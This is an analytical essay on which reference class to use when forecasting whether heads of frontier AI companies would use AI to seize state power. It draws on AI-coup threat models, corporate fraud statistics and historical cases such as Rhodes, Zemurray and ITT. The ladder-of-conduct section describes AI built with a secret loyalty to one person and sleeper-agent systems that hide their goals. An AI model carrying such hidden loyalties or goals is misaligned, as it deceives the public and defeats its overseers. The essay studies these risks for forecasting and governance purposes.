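# Choosing a reference class for the conduct of frontier AI lab leaders

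## The question and the conduct to be forecast

A few people run the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some researchers worry that one of them could use those systems to take political power. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out this worry in full in its April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. The report lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state, and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI's help. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. The report argues that AI systems that could do all those jobs while answering to one person would end that dependence. Such systems would surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development, far beyond anything available when the report came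 out.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that AI progress could go very badly in two ways: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could concentrate in a single person or company. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that commercial competition helps prevent such a concentration.

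No head of an AI company is known to have tried to seize a state, so a forecaster has no direct cases to count. The forecaster can instead look at people who resemble these leaders in some respect and ask how often they tried to seize a state. Car insurance illustrates the terms used in this method. Suppose that 8 in every 100 drivers under 25 in a town crashed last year. Drivers under 25 are the reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to a new case to help estimate how likely something is in it. The 8% is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in that class. If an insurer starts from 8% when a 22-year-old applies for a policy, before looking at her driving record, the insurer is using it as a prior, which is the probability given to an event before looking at evidence about the particular person.

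The 22-year-old may also be a nurse, a motorcyclist and the owner of an old van, and each description puts her in a class with a different rate (the reference class problem). The 8% figure also covers only one year, and the figure for a whole driving life would be higher. A base rate for the heads of AI companies likewise needs a unit, whether per person, per year in post or per real chance to act.

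The event to be forecast is a power grab, meaning an attempt to gain control of a state, or power comparable to a state's, by illegitimate means. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines an AI-enabled power grab more broadly, as any use of AI to seize control over existing institutions, including companies. It distinguishes this from extreme power concentration, a condition in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Either can happen without the other. Someone could take over one government without controlling any of the others, and a company could grow so rich that governments came to depend on its taxes and serve its interests, without anybody having seized anything. The forecast has to be of a power grab because it is based on other people's conduct, and only the grab is something a particular person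 decides to do.

"Illegitimate" is wider than "illegal". Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought and co-author of its report, has said he cannot be confident that United States law as written would forbid an army of robots that obeyed only the president, though he thinks such an army would plainly defeat the purpose of the Constitution. A definition that required a broken law could therefore miss the case people fear.

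### Who the lab leaders are

A lab leader is a person with final or near-final say over a company that builds the most capable AI systems. The definition includes near-final say because few of these people can act entirely alone. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, but Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, under the company's autumn 2026 prospectus, he has one vote among seven co-founders who together control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. It also reports that a separate trust elects most of the board. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but its much larger parent company, Alphabet, has its own chief executive. In China, lab leaders have even less of a final say, because the ruling party can override a private firm.

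Five candidate classes come up in arguments about these people: chief executives of large firms, venture-backed founders, heads of nonprofits, holders of new military technology, and office-holders who could become autocrats.

| Lab leader | Classes that fit well | Classes that fit in part |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Chief executive of a large firm; venture-backed founder | Head of a nonprofit (OpenAI began as one) |
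| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Chief executive of a large firm; venture-backed founder | Head of a nonprofit (Anthropic is a company with a public-benefit purpose) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Venture-backed founder, until Google bought DeepMind | Chief executive of a large firm (he heads a unit of one) |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Chief executive of a large firm; venture-backed founder in Facebook's early years | None |
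| Elon Musk, xAI | Chief executive of a large firm; venture-backed founder | Office-holder (an unelected presidential adviser in 2025) |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | None | Venture-backed founder (his own hedge fund paid for the lab) |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | Venture-backed founder | None |
| The chief executive of Alibaba | Chief executive of a large firm | None |

The table omits holders of new military technology because all of the leaders belong to that class if frontier AI counts as a military technology, and none do otherwise. None of the leaders holds an office from which politicians have usually made themselves autocrats. This makes them harder to compare with heads of government, who supply much of the modern evidence on how people behave when absolute power comes within reach. The classes that fit the leaders best consist of people who were almost never in a position to take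 over a state.

### A ladder of conduct

People arguing about whether lab leaders deserve trust tend to conflate very different acts. Ranking these acts by how close each comes to control of a state helps to separate them.

1. Misleading a board: withholding or misstating facts that directors need in order to supervise the company.
2. Breaking the law to win a market, for example by selling a product without a licence that competitors had to obtain.
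3. Evading a regulator, by hiding activity from officials or obstructing their inquiries.
4. Buying political influence through donations, lobbying and well-placed hires, with bribery at the far end.
5. Building AI that secretly serves one person. Forethought calls this a secret loyalty: the system appears to put the law and the public good first while covertly advancing the interests of one person or a small group.
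6. Seizing a state.

The rungs are not ordered by illegality. Much of rung four is lawful in the United States, while rungs one to three include conduct that sends people to prison. People can also reach a higher rung without having done what is on the lower ones, so a general who stages a coup may never have misled a board.

The lower rungs are largely commercial rule-breaking, which means breaking the law or deceiving others to hide losses, raise money or win markets. Courts and regulators keep records of it, so one can roughly estimate how common it is, though only for the cases that came to light. Historians have documented rung six well, but rung five has no such history. Forethought points to laboratory demonstrations of "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. These demonstrations bear on whether rung five is technically possible, but not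 on how often an executive with the means to do it would choose to.

Using the base rate for one kind of misconduct to forecast a more serious kind can produce an enormous error. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 executives break the law to win a market, and that one of those 150 also tries to seize a state. The base rate is 15% for the lawbreaking and 0.1% for the attempted seizure, so a forecaster who used the first rate for the second would overstate the danger 150-fold. Learning that an executive broke the law does raise the chance that he is the one who attempts a seizure, but only from 0.1% to about 0.7%, because the other 149 lawbreakers never try. How far commercial rule-breaking actually predicts a power grab by the same person, which this report calls transfer, is an empirical question that these invented numbers do not settle.

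A leader can reach either of the top two rungs without the other. Forethought observes that AI executives have reasons to want AI systems loyal to themselves even if they don't intend to seize power later, since such systems serve their everyday goals. In a follow-up story to its scenario *AI 2027*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes a fictional chief executive who secretly makes his company's AI loyal to him and leaves for later the decision whether to use it. That puts him on rung five, and he reaches rung six, a power grab, once he turns the systems towards control of the government. A head of state might reach rung six without any secret loyalty, by openly demanding that military AI obey him.

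Davidson makes a similar distinction when he discusses motives. He told Daniel Filan in episode 46 of the AI risk podcast *AXRP* that he thought it quite likely that chief executives would use their control of AI to increase their own influence at the margin. He was much less sure that one of them would ever take a really egregious step, such as creating a secret loyalty. So a person can expect a good deal of conduct around rung four and still doubt that much of it escalates to higher rungs.

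### Willing, able and succeeding

For a lab leader to end up in control of a state by a power grab, three things have to be true. He must have a real chance to do it (he is able), he must try when the chance comes (he is willing), and the attempt must work. Written as probabilities:

P(seizes power) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if he tries)

The middle term concerns character and motive. Its historical counterpart is the rate given opportunity, the share of people with a real chance to seize power who tried to. A raw count of coups by business executives depends on ability as well as willingness, and nearly all executives in history had almost no ability to seize power. The near-absence of such coups is therefore weak evidence of what the same people would have done with an army that obeyed them.

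The distinction between what a leader could do and what a leader would do is old in this field. The AI Futures Project quotes an email, disclosed in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, in which Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, objected to "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". His objection was to the ability, and it did not depend on believing that anyone would use it.

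Most of the public argument over whether AI will concentrate power is also about ability. 80,000 Hours, for example, says power might stay spread out because AI may never become capable enough, because automated AI research may not give any one developer a lasting lead, or because regulators and voters may react in time. None of these reasons depends on what lab leaders are like. Another reason on its list does concern willingness, since a person who suspects that his AI does not really share his goals may not dare to rely on it for a coup.

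People disagree about how much that fear would restrain anyone. Filan argued on AXRP that the head of an AI lab already has a comfortable life, and that even a one-in-twenty chance that the AI has hidden goals of its own ought to put such a person off. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks that a plotter might need unreasonable confidence in systems whose goals he cannot inspect. Davidson answered that a leader who had already judged a system safe enough to release would see little added danger in making it loyal to himself, though he granted that a company seriously worried about misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) would hesitate to spread its systems so widely. His answer works best for leaders who are complacent about the technology, since Filan's argument still mostly holds for those who take misalignment seriously.

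The three terms also affect one another, which the formula does not show. Forethought suggests that leaders might only contemplate seizing power once they see a clear opportunity. If so, willingness is not a fixed trait that can be inferred from a person's past, and a safeguard that removes the opportunity may also remove the wish. Willingness also does not require malice. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people prepared to seize power would have other bad traits, but it allows that somebody might take power reluctantly, as a lesser evil than a race to build unsafe AI. Searching the record only for malicious people would miss such a person.

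### Two published guesses

Two numbers come up when people ask how likely all this is. Both are guesses by their makers' own account.

Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if AI itself does not take over, the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator is between 2% and 20%. By "dictator" they mean someone with effective control of all or most of the world. The team adds that the probability would be larger if it included small groups seizing power together. These figures appear at the start of the story about the fictional chief executive. The story assumes that developers manage to give AI the goals they intend, that checking an AI's goals remains hard enough that nobody notices the plot, that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that the chief executive is a power-hungry man who takes the opportunity when it comes. The team leaves readers to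 judge how dubious the last assumption is.

The assumptions are part of the story, whereas the percentages are conditional only on the one statement about AI takeover. The 2% to 20% range must therefore depend on a judgement about how many chief executives are power-hungry, but the team does not state that judgement, and it could be almost anything. If a chief executive gets a real chance in half of all futures and half of all attempts succeed, then 2% overall implies that he would take the chance 8% of the time, and 20% implies 80%. Someone who thought such chances were rarer would have to believe that chief executives were more likely to take them to reach the same totals.

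Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a number he called "very made up" on AXRP. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies will build superintelligent AI and that the people who run them will face few effective checks. He thought the remaining steps were less likely, because an executive might find the decisive act a step too far, the world might have put safeguards in place by then, or the technical side of the plan might fail. He suggested that two steps at 40% each would give roughly the right probability.

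Two steps at 40% each multiply to 16%. Getting down to 10% would take a third step at a little over 60%, or two steps at about 32% each. Davidson also noticed that a coup could come through the companies or through the government, and he wondered whether he should add the two routes, which would raise the total. If each route had a 16% chance and the two were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be about 29%. This doesn't show that he made an error, since he said he was thinking aloud, but it does mean that the 10% is no more precise than a range from several per cent to thirty.

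Davidson's 10% and the AI Futures Project's 2% to 20% are estimates of different events, so 10% falling within the range doesn't show that the two sources agree. A president who used AI to overthrow the constitutional order of the United States would count towards Davidson's figure but not the AI Futures Project's, as would a cabal of three executives in Washington. The head of a Chinese company who came to rule the world from Beijing would count towards the AI Futures Project's range but not necessarily towards Davidson's figure. The conditions also differ. The range applies only "if there is no AI takeover", and removing that condition means multiplying by the chance that there is none. With Davidson's own rough figure of 10% for AI takeover, 2% to 20% becomes 1.8% to 18%, and with a more pessimistic 50% it becomes 1% to 10%.

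Both guesses depend on how likely a lab leader is to try to seize power, and neither is supported by evidence on that point. A reference class could inform this estimate, because there are precedents, though imperfect ones, for how people behave when power comes within reach. The chance that AI will be capable enough, that one company will pull far ahead, or that a hidden loyalty will survive inspection depends on technology and institutions with no close precedent, so it can't be estimated by counting past founders or generals.

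The estimate also depends heavily on this step. Davidson did not label his two steps, but the natural reading of his preceding remarks is that one is the decision to act (with some allowance for safeguards arriving first) and the other is whether the plan works. If the second stays at 40%, raising the first from 5% to 70% raises the product from 2% to 28%. A view about character alone can therefore move the total across more than the whole range that the AI Futures team reported.

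A reference class gives a rate per person, but both guesses concern whether any such person acts, so the forecast also depends on how many leaders the technology gives a real chance to act. If six lab leaders each had that chance and each had a 5% probability of taking it, independently of the others, the probability that at least one would try would be about 26%. If a single company had a commanding lead, as in the AI Futures story, only one leader would have the chance and the probability would stay at 5%.

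## What makes a reference class usable

Any estimate of how likely a lab leader is to take a real chance at power has to be based on some class of people, and the choice of class can matter more than the accuracy of the count. Elon Musk, for example, fits at least in part into three candidate classes: chief executives, venture-backed founders and former presidential advisers. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 chief executives of large firms has ever tried to seize a state, along with 1 in 1,000 venture-backed founders and 1 in 20 close advisers to heads of government. These numbers are invented and are no comment on Musk. A forecaster could then defend 0.01%, 0.1% or 5% for him, a 500-fold range. Better data would not settle which figure to use, because all three rates could be exactly right for their classes.

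A reference class based on everything known about a lab leader isn't usable. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show in court that the spill doubled her risk. If her lawyers define her reference class by every fact about her, it has only one member and supports no statistical inference. They have to leave some facts out, and their estimate of her risk before the spill depends on which ones they omit.

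### Rival theories of probability

The frequentist interpretation defines a probability as how often something happens in a class, so somebody must choose the class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of every major rival interpretation have the same problem. The classical interpretation takes the share of equally possible outcomes, so somebody must decide how to divide up the outcomes. The logical interpretation measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so the answer depends on which evidence is included, such as Musk's role as a founder or his role as an adviser. The propensity interpretation defines a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, so somebody must decide what belongs to the set-up.

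Subjectivists treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. If they require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another, they need no reference class, but then 0.01% and 5% are equally acceptable. Hájek objects that theories that avoid the problem this way leave it unclear why anyone should act on the number. If subjectivists require beliefs to match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief, and Devanesan replies that the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations to go by. A forecaster who calls 5% "just my credence" has the same difficulty.

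Hájek thinks that treating every probability as conditional removes half of the problem. The probability of a power grab given that a man is a founder and the probability given that he is a presidential adviser are then different quantities, so both figures can be true. A forecaster still has to decide which one to rely on.

### Proposed remedies

Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts this rule but corrects it by allowing only relevant features to narrow the class. A feature is relevant if it correlates with the outcome, as the number of bathrooms in a house does with its price. The ideal class then contains everyone who shares all the relevant features.

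A reference class for Musk might be venture-backed founders who run large firms and have advised a head of government. Hardly anybody else fits that description, and small classes are especially uninformative about rare acts. If a class has 30 members and none of them tried to seize power, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 members with no attempts.

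When the ideal class is too small, the forecaster must use wider ones, which may conflict. Franklin borrows an old example in which 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. He says nobody has solved the problem of what to conclude about a Texan philosopher, and he warns that any combination of such conflicting rates is unreliable even if it happens to be correct. Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion without more information about the overlap. For AI companies, the overlap consists mostly of the lab leaders themselves.

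Cheng wanted a more objective way to choose. He compares the choice of a class to fitting a curve through data on students' grades and hours of study. A curve that is too simple misses the real relationship, and one that bends to meet every point picks up random noise and predicts badly for new students. A class that is too broad resembles the simple curve, while one that is too narrow resembles the overcomplicated one. Statisticians have scoring rules for balancing fit against complexity, and Cheng proposed that courts use them to choose between classes. One such rule, which Franklin names in discussing the proposal, is Akaike's information criterion:

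AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities a model estimates from the data, L is the probability the fitted model gives to what happened, and a lower score is better. Suppose a researcher has records of 400 founders and 600 hired managers, and exactly one of the 1,000, a founder, tried to seize a state. Treating them as one class means estimating one rate, 0.1%, and gives a score of about 17.8. Splitting them means estimating two rates, 0.25% for founders and zero for hired managers, and gives about 18.0. Statisticians would call that a tie, yet the choice changes a founder's estimated risk by a factor of two and a half. With so few attempts on record, the rule can't choose the reference class, as Cheng wants it to.

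Cheng also limits his claim to the courtroom. He says nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything, but a court only has to decide which side's proposed class is better. A forecaster has no opposing sides to narrow the choice to two classes. Franklin adds that statisticians disagree about the theory behind such rules, since some think a good curve should be smooth and do not care whether its formula is simple.

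The most optimistic result, from Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), concerns predictions about many people at once. They consider a hospital with two models that predict whether patients will be readmitted. Both models match the records for every group anyone has checked, but they disagree about many patients. To reduce the disagreement, Roth and Tolbert separate the patients for whom model A predicts a clearly higher risk from those for whom model B does, and take the larger group. The models' average predictions for that group differ, so at least one model must be wrong about how many of these patients were readmitted. Correcting that model lowers its average squared error. Since that error can't fall below zero, repeated corrections must eventually stop, and the two models then rarely disagree by much.

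The method needs only a modest amount of data by the standards of a hospital or an insurer. In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, it takes at most 34,000 records to make two reasonably good models agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. They say that the method does not solve the problem for a single individual.

A forecast about lab leaders is one of the hard cases. The companies discussed so far have only eight leaders. Suppose one forecaster thinks each leader would take a real opportunity 1% of the time, and another thinks 20%. If all eight had the opportunity and none took it, the first forecaster would have given that outcome a probability of 92% and the second 17%. Even this evidence would favour the lower figure by only about five and a half to one, and it would come after the danger the forecast was meant to anticipate.

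A tolerance of five percentage points is also too loose for a rare act, since estimates of 0.1% and 4% would count as agreeing. By Roth and Tolbert's formula, a tolerance ten times tighter requires about 3,000 times as much data, other things being equal. Historians could supply records of thousands of past executives and officers, and the method might well improve predictions about people like them. But it assumes that the records come from the same population as the people whose conduct it predicts, so it can't settle the original question of whether lab leaders belong to that population.

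### Trading one class for another

Disputes over which class to use often become what forecasters call "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing its own class and neither changes its mind. Someone who thinks the fear of a power grab is overblown compares lab leaders with chief executives, who almost never seize control of a state. A worried opponent compares them with rulers who had absolute power within reach. Cheng describes the same behaviour in litigation. A plaintiff with cancer will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of the disease, and the defendant will point out that she smokes. A jury would reject an absurd class, such as women who own blue handbags and like sushi, but lawyers know this and offer only plausible classes, and a jury's intuition is little help in choosing among those.

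Forecasters have disagreed partly about vocabulary. Taking the "outside view" originally meant setting aside the details of a case and relying on statistics from similar past cases. In June 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped found the AI Futures Project, proposed that people stop using the phrase (noted in *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum). He had noticed people applying it to extrapolated trends, deference to experts, and even the feeling that a claim sounded like science fiction. Research had shown that reference classes can improve predictions, and he thought people were using that research to make hunches seem credible. He wanted people to keep using reference classes, but to say which one they were using and why.

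Some of the people who replied were more sceptical of classes than he was. One predicted that people would relabel their hunches "reference class forecasting", and proposed a stricter standard, under which a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Every class proposed for lab leaders probably fails that standard, because no past executive or general had machines that could replace the people he depended on. This is a good reason to treat any resulting rate as tentative.

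Others replied in defence of the outside view that all forecasting methods are open to motivated reasoning, and that people who stop consulting past cases may well use something worse. This defence is stronger when forecasters have no good theory to use instead. Engineers could land people on the Moon without counting previous landings because they had physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of what an executive does when an army will obey him. A forecaster who refuses every reference class is therefore left with intuition about character, and the published guesses of 2% to 20% and 10% came more or less from intuition. Other people can at least check a forecast against the cases in an imperfect class.

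### Five tests

Setting the standards for a reference class before looking at the rates makes it harder for a forecaster to choose a class because of the answer it gives. The difficulties above suggest five standards.

1. Is the act the same? The class has to supply a rate for power grabs, not for fraud, bribery or anything else lower on the ladder of conduct.
2. Did the members have the opportunity? If 1 in 10,000 of them tried to seize power but only 1 in 1,000 ever had a real chance, and nobody tried without one, the rate given opportunity is 10%.
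3. Were their incentives and restraints alike? This covers what they stood to gain, what failure would have cost them, and who could have refused to help. Attempts are too rare for anyone to measure which of these features are relevant, so a forecaster has to argue for them openly. Franklin thinks such background beliefs deserve the scrutiny of an expert committee or a cross-examination.
4. Were they selected in a similar way? Investors, voters and dictators promote different sorts of people. The researcher's own selection matters too, since a list of famous usurpers omits everyone who had the chance and declined.
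5. Can a researcher count both the cases and the non-cases? A rate needs the people who did not act as well as those who did.

The effect on the forecast depends on which test a class fails. If the class records a different act, its rate doesn't measure the conduct being forecast, and if nobody can count its members, the forecaster can't calculate a rate. If most members had no opportunity to act, the raw rate is too low, but a forecaster who can estimate how many did can correct it as in the second test. If members differ from lab leaders in their incentives or in how they were selected, the rate is still usable, but the forecaster has to argue for the direction and size of the error. No class is likely to pass all five tests, because its members would have to almost be lab leaders themselves.

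Commanders of presidential guards, the troops who protect a head of state, are one possible reference class. A commander who turns on his president, as the head of Niger's guard did in 2023, is trying to take over a state, which is the act in question. He also has the opportunity, because he controls armed men around the palace. Commanders who serve quietly leave few records, but a country usually has one such commander at a time, so a researcher can count years of command instead of names. With invented numbers, 60 countries over 50 years make 3,000 years of command. Fifteen attempts would then be a rate of 0.5% a year, or about 5% over ten years in the post.

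The class does badly on the other two tests. A guard commander needs soldiers who may refuse him, risks execution if he fails, and often serves in a country where earlier coups have succeeded. A lab leader with loyal AI might not need anyone's consent, but he has wealth and standing to lose and may live under much stronger courts. Selection also differs, because presidents choose guard commanders largely for loyalty, while most lab leaders rose by founding companies and persuading investors. Selection for loyalty should make the guards' rate lower than the lab leaders', and a history of successful coups should make it higher. The 5% would therefore be a rate for the right act among people with a real opportunity, but we could not tell from it whether the figure for a lab leader should be higher or lower.

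## Chief executives of large firms

Comparing lab leaders with the chief executives of large firms has several advantages. Six of the eight lab leaders fit the class at least in part, because several labs are very large companies or belong to one. The class has thousands of members, and only a class of that size can show that an act is rare. Most lab leaders work under the same constraints as other chief executives, including outside auditors, boards that can dismiss them and shareholders who can sue. Economists have spent decades measuring how often large firms break the rules.

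In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that 10% of large US public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Securities fraud means misleading investors about something important, by making a false statement or leaving something out. They also estimated that 41% of these companies were misreporting their accounts.

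### How an auditor's collapse exposed hidden fraud

Researchers can only count the frauds that somebody discovers. To get from those to the total, they have to know how likely a fraud is to be discovered:

P(fraud) = P(fraud and caught) / P(caught, if fraud)

The top of the fraction is on record. The bottom is hard to find, because nobody has a list of undiscovered frauds.

The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen offered a way to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies, including Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. The scandal brought Andersen down, and its clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, as did journalists, investors betting against the companies, and the companies' own directors. Because the collapse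 was unexpected, the clients could not have cleaned up their accounts in advance.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such frauds emerged at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often and the extra scrutiny of the Andersen clients exposed every fraud there, ordinary scrutiny caught one fraud in three.

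Dyck and colleagues made this comparison with four different records of misconduct. The share that ordinary scrutiny caught was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for restatements (corrections to past accounts, excluding clerical errors), 47% for shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud, and 52% for enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. New auditors are much better placed to find bad accounts than offences like price-fixing, so they trusted the two accounting measures most. Pooling those two gave a detection rate of 33%, with an interval of 24% to 45%.

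The headline estimates come from dividing the rates of detected cases by 0.33. Shareholder lawsuits eventually caught about 3.4% of large companies in an average year, which gives an estimate of about 10%. Restatements caught about 13.5%, which gives 41%. Dyck and colleagues warn against reading the 41% as the rate of severe misreporting, since they had no good way to remove inconsequential cases.

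Even the 10% figure counts only alleged fraud, because the companies settled, for at least $3 million each, before any court could decide whether someone had meant to deceive. Some of the cases involve no false accounts. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with Christie's.

### Doubts about the 10%

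The data cover 1998 to 2005, which includes the dot-com boom and crash. The estimate peaks at 14.6% for 2000–2001 and falls to 7.0% by 2004–2005. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, but Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it reduced fraud. Their figure describes American companies two decades ago and may be too high or too low for today's.

The method also depends on Andersen's clients being no more dishonest than other companies. If they had committed fraud 50% more often, ordinary scrutiny would be catching about half of all frauds, and the 10% estimate would drop to about 7%. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for the years before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. However, *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news in a timely fashion?* reports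 that Andersen's clients in Houston, where Enron had its headquarters, were slower to reflect bad news in their earnings than its rivals' clients there. This probably matters little for the national estimate, because excluding Texas companies hardly changed the detection rates.

Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded and the two groups should have looked alike. They did for restatements and SEC actions, but the rate of shareholder lawsuits at other companies was only 63% of the rate at former Andersen clients. With 53 cases in all, that gap could easily be chance, but the reported p-value is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.3. The check therefore doesn't rule out a lasting difference between the groups in the lawsuit record, which supplies the 3.4%.

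By contrast, the assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's clients could make the estimate too low, since some frauds may have stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate a lower bound. That holds only if Andersen's clients were typical and their new auditors applied the same standards as other companies' auditors. A nervous new auditor might have demanded corrections to borderline accounts that another auditor would have let pass, and the method would count those corrections as hidden fraud.

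The estimate also depends on the detection rate, and using the lawsuits' own rate of 47% gives 7.2% of companies a year instead of 10%. The interval of 7% to 14% doesn't account for any of these doubts, since it comes from dividing 3.4% by the two ends of the pooled detection rate. The central estimate has also fallen over time. It was one company in seven in a 2014 draft of the same study (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*) and 11% in the 2021 version.

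More recently, Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg (2025), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations*, recruited nearly a thousand executives from US-listed companies. Some answered a direct survey, and Herbold (2025), in *Gauging the True Rate of Corporate Earnings Manipulation*, reports that none of them admitted to accounting fraud at their company between 2018 and 2023. Others took part in a list experiment. Half of them saw a list of harmless statements, such as having a long commute, and the other half saw the same list with a statement about fraud added. Everyone reported only how many statements were true of them, so nobody could tell who had admitted to fraud. The difference between the two groups' averages gave an estimate that 12.4% of companies had committed it over about five years. List experiments are noisy, and this one covered a narrower kind of fraud over a longer period,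 so it neither confirms nor refutes a yearly rate of 10%. But it suggests that serious misreporting did not disappear after 2002.

### From companies to people, and from years to careers

The 10% from Dyck and colleagues is a share of companies, so it doesn't mean that one chief executive in ten is a fraudster. A finance chief or a division head can commit fraud without the chief executive knowing. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) examined 347 companies that the SEC accused of accounting fraud in cases from 1998 to 2007. The SEC named the chief executive as having some involvement in 72% of them. If the same share applied to the 10%, about 7% of chief executives would be involved in an alleged fraud in a given year. It may not apply to large firms, because half of the companies in the SEC's cases had less than about $100 million in assets, and the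 head of a much larger company is probably less involved in the bookkeeping.

Figures on dismissals have similar problems, although they look more personal. *Global study on CEO trends*, by PwC's consultancy Strategy& (2017), found that ethical lapses accounted for 5.3% of changes of chief executive at the world's 2,500 largest public companies from 2012 to 2016. Because that is a share of departures, it would amount to fewer than 1% of all chief executives a year if one company in seven replaced its chief executive each year. The definition in Strategy&'s *CEO turnover at record high* also covers dismissals over other people's misconduct, so some of those dismissed may have done nothing wrong.

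The yearly figure also should not be compounded, because a company that is committing fraud in one year is often still committing the same fraud in the next. A 10% yearly chance would give a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one fraud in ten years only if the years were independent. Dyck and colleagues used lawsuits covering 241 frauds over 464 company-years, an average of nearly two years each. Beasley and colleagues found an average of 31 months in the SEC's cases.

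If 10% of companies are committing fraud at any time and each fraud lasts 1.93 years, about 5.2% of all companies start one each year, or 5.8% of those not already committing one. As a rough correction, the chance that a company stays clean for ten years is then 0.9 × 0.942⁹, or about 53%, so about 47% of companies would commit at least one fraud. This estimate assumes that every company is equally prone to fraud, and the number of offenders could be very different if they aren't. If only a third of companies were ever inclined to it, the same yearly 10% would mean that about 31% committed a fraud at some point in the decade.

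Published estimates of misreporting differ widely depending on whether they cover a year or a career. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, modeled a chief executive who can raise the share price by misstating earnings in breach of US accounting rules. She estimated that 60% of chief executives do so at least once. *Fraud Power Laws* cites the same work for an estimate that 10% to 22% of firms misreport in any one year. Both figures could be correct readings of her work. Either way, misconduct this common does little to help a forecaster identify the rare person who would seize a state.

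### Company heads who moved against governments

The fraud studies cover the less serious forms of misconduct. A few company heads have done much worse, and three of them are often mentioned.

Cecil Rhodes came closest to attacking a state with his own forces. In 1895 he was prime minister of the Cape Colony and ran both the diamond company De Beers and the British South Africa Company, which governed territory under a royal charter and had its own armed police. He wanted British control of the Transvaal, a neighbouring Boer republic with enormous goldfields. Rhodes paid for weapons that his associates smuggled to Johannesburg for an uprising by foreign residents, while his lieutenant Leander Starr Jameson waited at the border with a force drawn largely from the company's police. The uprising faltered, but Jameson invaded anyway with 500 to 600 men, apparently without Rhodes's final approval,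 and surrendered within days. Rhodes resigned as prime minister and a committee of the House of Commons condemned his conduct, but he never stood trial. Historians still disagree about how much the British Colonial Secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, knew beforehand.

Samuel Zemurray, an American banana trader, had more success in Honduras. The State Department was backing a loan agreement that would have put Honduran customs revenue under bankers' control and threatened the tax breaks he wanted. Zemurray financed a former president, Manuel Bonilla, who sailed from New Orleans in December 1910 with a small band of mercenaries and captured ports on the northern coast early in 1911. The United States then brokered a settlement that removed the sitting president, and Bonilla won the election that followed. His government gave Zemurray's company land and tax concessions.

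The telephone conglomerate ITT had a large stake in Chile's telephone company in 1970, and its managers expected Salvador Allende, a socialist, to nationalise the company if he became president. ITT's chief executive, Harold Geneen, offered the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) money to support a rival candidate. The CIA would not handle the money, but a US Senate committee reported in 1975 that the agency had advised ITT on how to deliver funds and that ITT had passed about $350,000 to the rival's campaign. After Allende came first in the vote, Geneen offered up to $1 million for a plan to stop Chile's congress from confirming him. The Chilean military overthrew Allende in 1973, but no public evidence shows that ITT took part in the coup. Geneen's known actions belong on rung four, buying political influence, though his second offer was meant to keep the winner of an election out of office.

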